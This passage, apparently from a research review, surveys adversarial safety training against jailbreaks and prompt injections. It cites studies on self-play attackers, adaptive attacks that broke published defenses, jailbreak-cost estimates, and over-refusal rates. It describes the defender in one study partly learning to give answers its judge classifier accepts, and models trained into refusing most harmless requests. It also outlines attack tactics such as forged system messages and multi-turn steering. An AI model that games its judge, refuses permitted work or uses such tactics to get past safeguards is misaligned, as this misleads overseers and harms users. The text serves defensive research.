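These results are impressive against an attacker that could adapt, but its attacks probably stayed close to the training data. In every round, the attacker received three example jailbreaks, initially drawn from the same collection of role-plays and scenarios that the defenders had used for training. The experiment therefore shows that training on a few examples can make a model resist new attacks of a familiar kind. It provides little evidence about how the model would handle encoded requests, forged reasoning or long conversations.

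The 0% for gpt-oss-20b with fixed replies is also misleading, because that training lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%, and a model that can hardly answer anything won't give useful harmful answers either. With the student's own replies, the score was 88.4%. But the new method lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 80.8% to 59.2%.

### Training against a moving attacker

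Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, uses a wider range of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared it with training the same model on a fixed set of attacks. Both kinds of training also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 14B.

| Test | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
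| WildGuardTest attacks | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN persona prompts | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests in disguise, answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The first four rows are attack success rates. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them, but its resistance did not carry over fully to new benchmarks. The self-play defender did better on three of the four benchmarks. It had no advantage on DAN prompts, perhaps because they are well-known persona scripts and the fixed attacks already included something similar.

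Self-play improved resistance less against multi-turn attacks than against single-prompt ones. X-Teaming, an attack that plans its approach over several turns, succeeded on 76% of requests before self-play and 66% after. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt, fell by about half, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

A defender that faces a moving attacker may lose its resistance to attacks it no longer sees. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, address this problem together with the attacker's tendency to settle on a few tactics. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. Besides its usual reward, the attacker earns a bonus for using rare cells:

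bonus = (gain in entropy from this attack) / (gain from an attack in the rarest cell).

The bonus is zero if the entropy falls. The defender practices on new attacks and on old ones from an archive. If an old attack has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, its estimated chance of success is

(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

An attack with one success and no failures gets an estimated success rate of 67%. After two failures this falls to 40%, low enough for the system to remove the attack. The counts of successes and failures both shrink by a tenth every round, because results against an older version of the defender become less relevant.

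Late in training, the attacker used 88% of the 120 cells, compared with 46% for an earlier method called MAGIC. But the entropies were 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to using about 32 and 29 cells equally often. The attacker must therefore have used most of the additional cells only rarely.

Yu and colleagues tested the defenders on automated attacks not used in training, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests.

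| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B before | After | Llama 3.1 8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 12.2% | 26.7% | 5.6% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 10.3% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 17.8% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 22.2% | 34.7% | 7.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 22.8% |

The drop in GCG's success rate is the best sign that resistance spread, because GCG adds an optimized string to a request, whereas the defender trained on rewritten requests. But plain requests also succeeded less often, so part of the improvement comes from refusing harmful requests more often, however they are worded. Disguise still helped the attacker a good deal. On Qwen, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 49 percentage points more often than plain requests before the training and 31 points more often after it.

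Attacks spread over a conversation were again harder to resist. The grid covers only single prompts. When X-Teaming tried ten strategies for each request, training on single prompts reduced its success rate on Qwen from 94.9% to 79.1%. This suggests that such training only slightly repairs the weakness that gradual steering exploits.

The measured improvement also depends on the judge. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied the reward in training. On plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard flagged 25.0% of the original Qwen model's answers as harmful, and GPT-4o flagged 25.6%. After training, Qwen3Guard flagged 0.9% and GPT-4o flagged 12.2%. Unless the two tests used quite different requests, the defender had partly learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard accepts.

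### Leaving out whole tactics

Answering this question requires training a model on some tactics and testing it on others. *TRIDENT* (2025) comes close. It compares copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same harmful requests in different disguises. The requests were in the past tense for one copy, rewritten by an automated method called ReNeLLM for another, and disguised with a variety of tactics for a third. The tests included past-tense questions and personas.

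The copy with varied training was the safest. Training on one tactic also reduced the success of similar tactics, so the protection spread partially, a result between the first two rows of the table of predictions. However, the varied training may have included something like the test personas, so that copy's advantage may not come from resistance to unfamiliar tactics.

A fuller experiment would train one copy of a model on each tactic and test every copy on all of them. For each pair of tactics, the researcher could calculate

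spread = (relative fall in success of the other tactic) / (relative fall in success of the trained tactic).

Suppose that training on personas cuts their success rate from 40% to 4%, a fall of 90%. If the success rate of past-tense questions drops from 60% to 54%, a fall of 10%, the spread is 0.11 (10% divided by 90%), and the two tactics probably exploit different gaps. If it drops from 60% to 12%, a fall of 80%, the spread is 0.89, and the tactics probably share a weakness, provided that the model still answers harmless requests. Measuring the spread for every pair of tactics would show which ones belong together, and those groups might not match the ones that researchers have drawn up from reading prompts.

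A model trained on every known tactic would still face combinations of them. Fifty tactics make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* treats this as a game between a defender and an attacker who hides harmful intent by combining skills such as role-play and metaphor. It finds an inherent advantage for the attacker, who can create more combinations than the defender can realistically monitor. This matters less if resistance to two tactics carries over to their combination, because the developer then doesn't need examples of every pair.

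### Defenses that failed against adaptive attacks

Many published defenses looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers attacked each one with an adaptive method, such as reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model, and used a lot of computing power.

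| Kind of defense | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
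| | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

The rate for MELON is for an attacker who knows how the defense works, and it was 76% without that knowledge. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. The benchmarks also differ, so the table isn't a ranking of the defenses.

The three trained defenses are the most relevant to safety training. Automated attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning imitated system messages, a familiar form of false authority, in most of its attempts on the three defenses. The developers' training had therefore taught the models to resist particular attacks but not false authority in general.

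Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers optimized new attacks during training, and then only to the kinds of attack they had used. This favors self-play over fixed datasets, but it also suggests that GPT-5.6 may be robust mainly to the kinds of attack that GPT-Red writes.

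An attack with nearly unlimited computing power can show that a defense is breakable, but it doesn't measure how much more work the defense made the attacker do. A defense that made attacks take a hundred times as much work would still score close to zero if the attacker eventually succeeded every time.

### Refusals and classifiers

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures that cost. In July 2026 it published a ranking of four leading models, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The group broke known jailbreaks into basic parts, built a toolkit that recombines them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical or cyber attacks.

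The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. An attack on Grok that worked in every field cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. By this estimate, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are at least 240 times as expensive to break in every field as Grok.

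These figures apply to an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also kept some attacks out of the test, so the absence of a universal jailbreak doesn't mean a model is secure.

According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. If so, much of the difference between these models comes from what each developer has done, not from a weakness that nobody can repair. But those defenses include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that read its reasoning. A filter can block a harmful answer that the model was willing to give, so Claude's and GPT's high scores don't show how well refusal training generalized in either model.

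The distinction matters because a developer can improve a filter without changing the model, as seems to have happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro and dangerous biology questions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against injections without the protections around the model, so those tests measure what the model learned.

Filters also have gaps. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, all classifiers of this kind, and three failed more than 90% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary notes about office procedure, and a detector strict enough to catch those would also block many genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

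### The cost in refused requests

Training against jailbreaks can easily make a model refuse too much. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and several studies report how many a model still answers after training. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, almost eliminated harmful answers but did very badly on XSTest.

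| Training | Model | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 0.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| DACE | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Self-RedTeam and DACE probably avoid the problem because half of their starting prompts are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious and earns a reward if the defender refuses, so the defender has to learn to tell them from harmful requests. Private reasoning also helped in Self-RedTeam. The Llama defender answered 93.6% of the disguised harmless requests with it and 52.8% without it.

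Consistency training had a clearer drawback. After Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to give the same reply with and without jailbreak text around a request, it answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A version trained to match its internal activations instead answered 88.3%, close to the original model's rate, but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. The tests had only 191 harmless requests, so both figures are uncertain. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to prevent over-refusal, and they expect adding them would help.

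Training against academic framing may cause more refusals of harmless questions than self-play did. XSTest questions ask for harmless things, so a model that understands them can answer safely. Coursework on hazardous chemistry or biology is closer to what a model should refuse, and the strictest models in Marshall and colleagues' biology test already refused more than a fifth of the questions they should have answered. A developer who trains a model against tutor roles and exam questions would therefore need to test it on real coursework in the same subjects, which none of these studies did.
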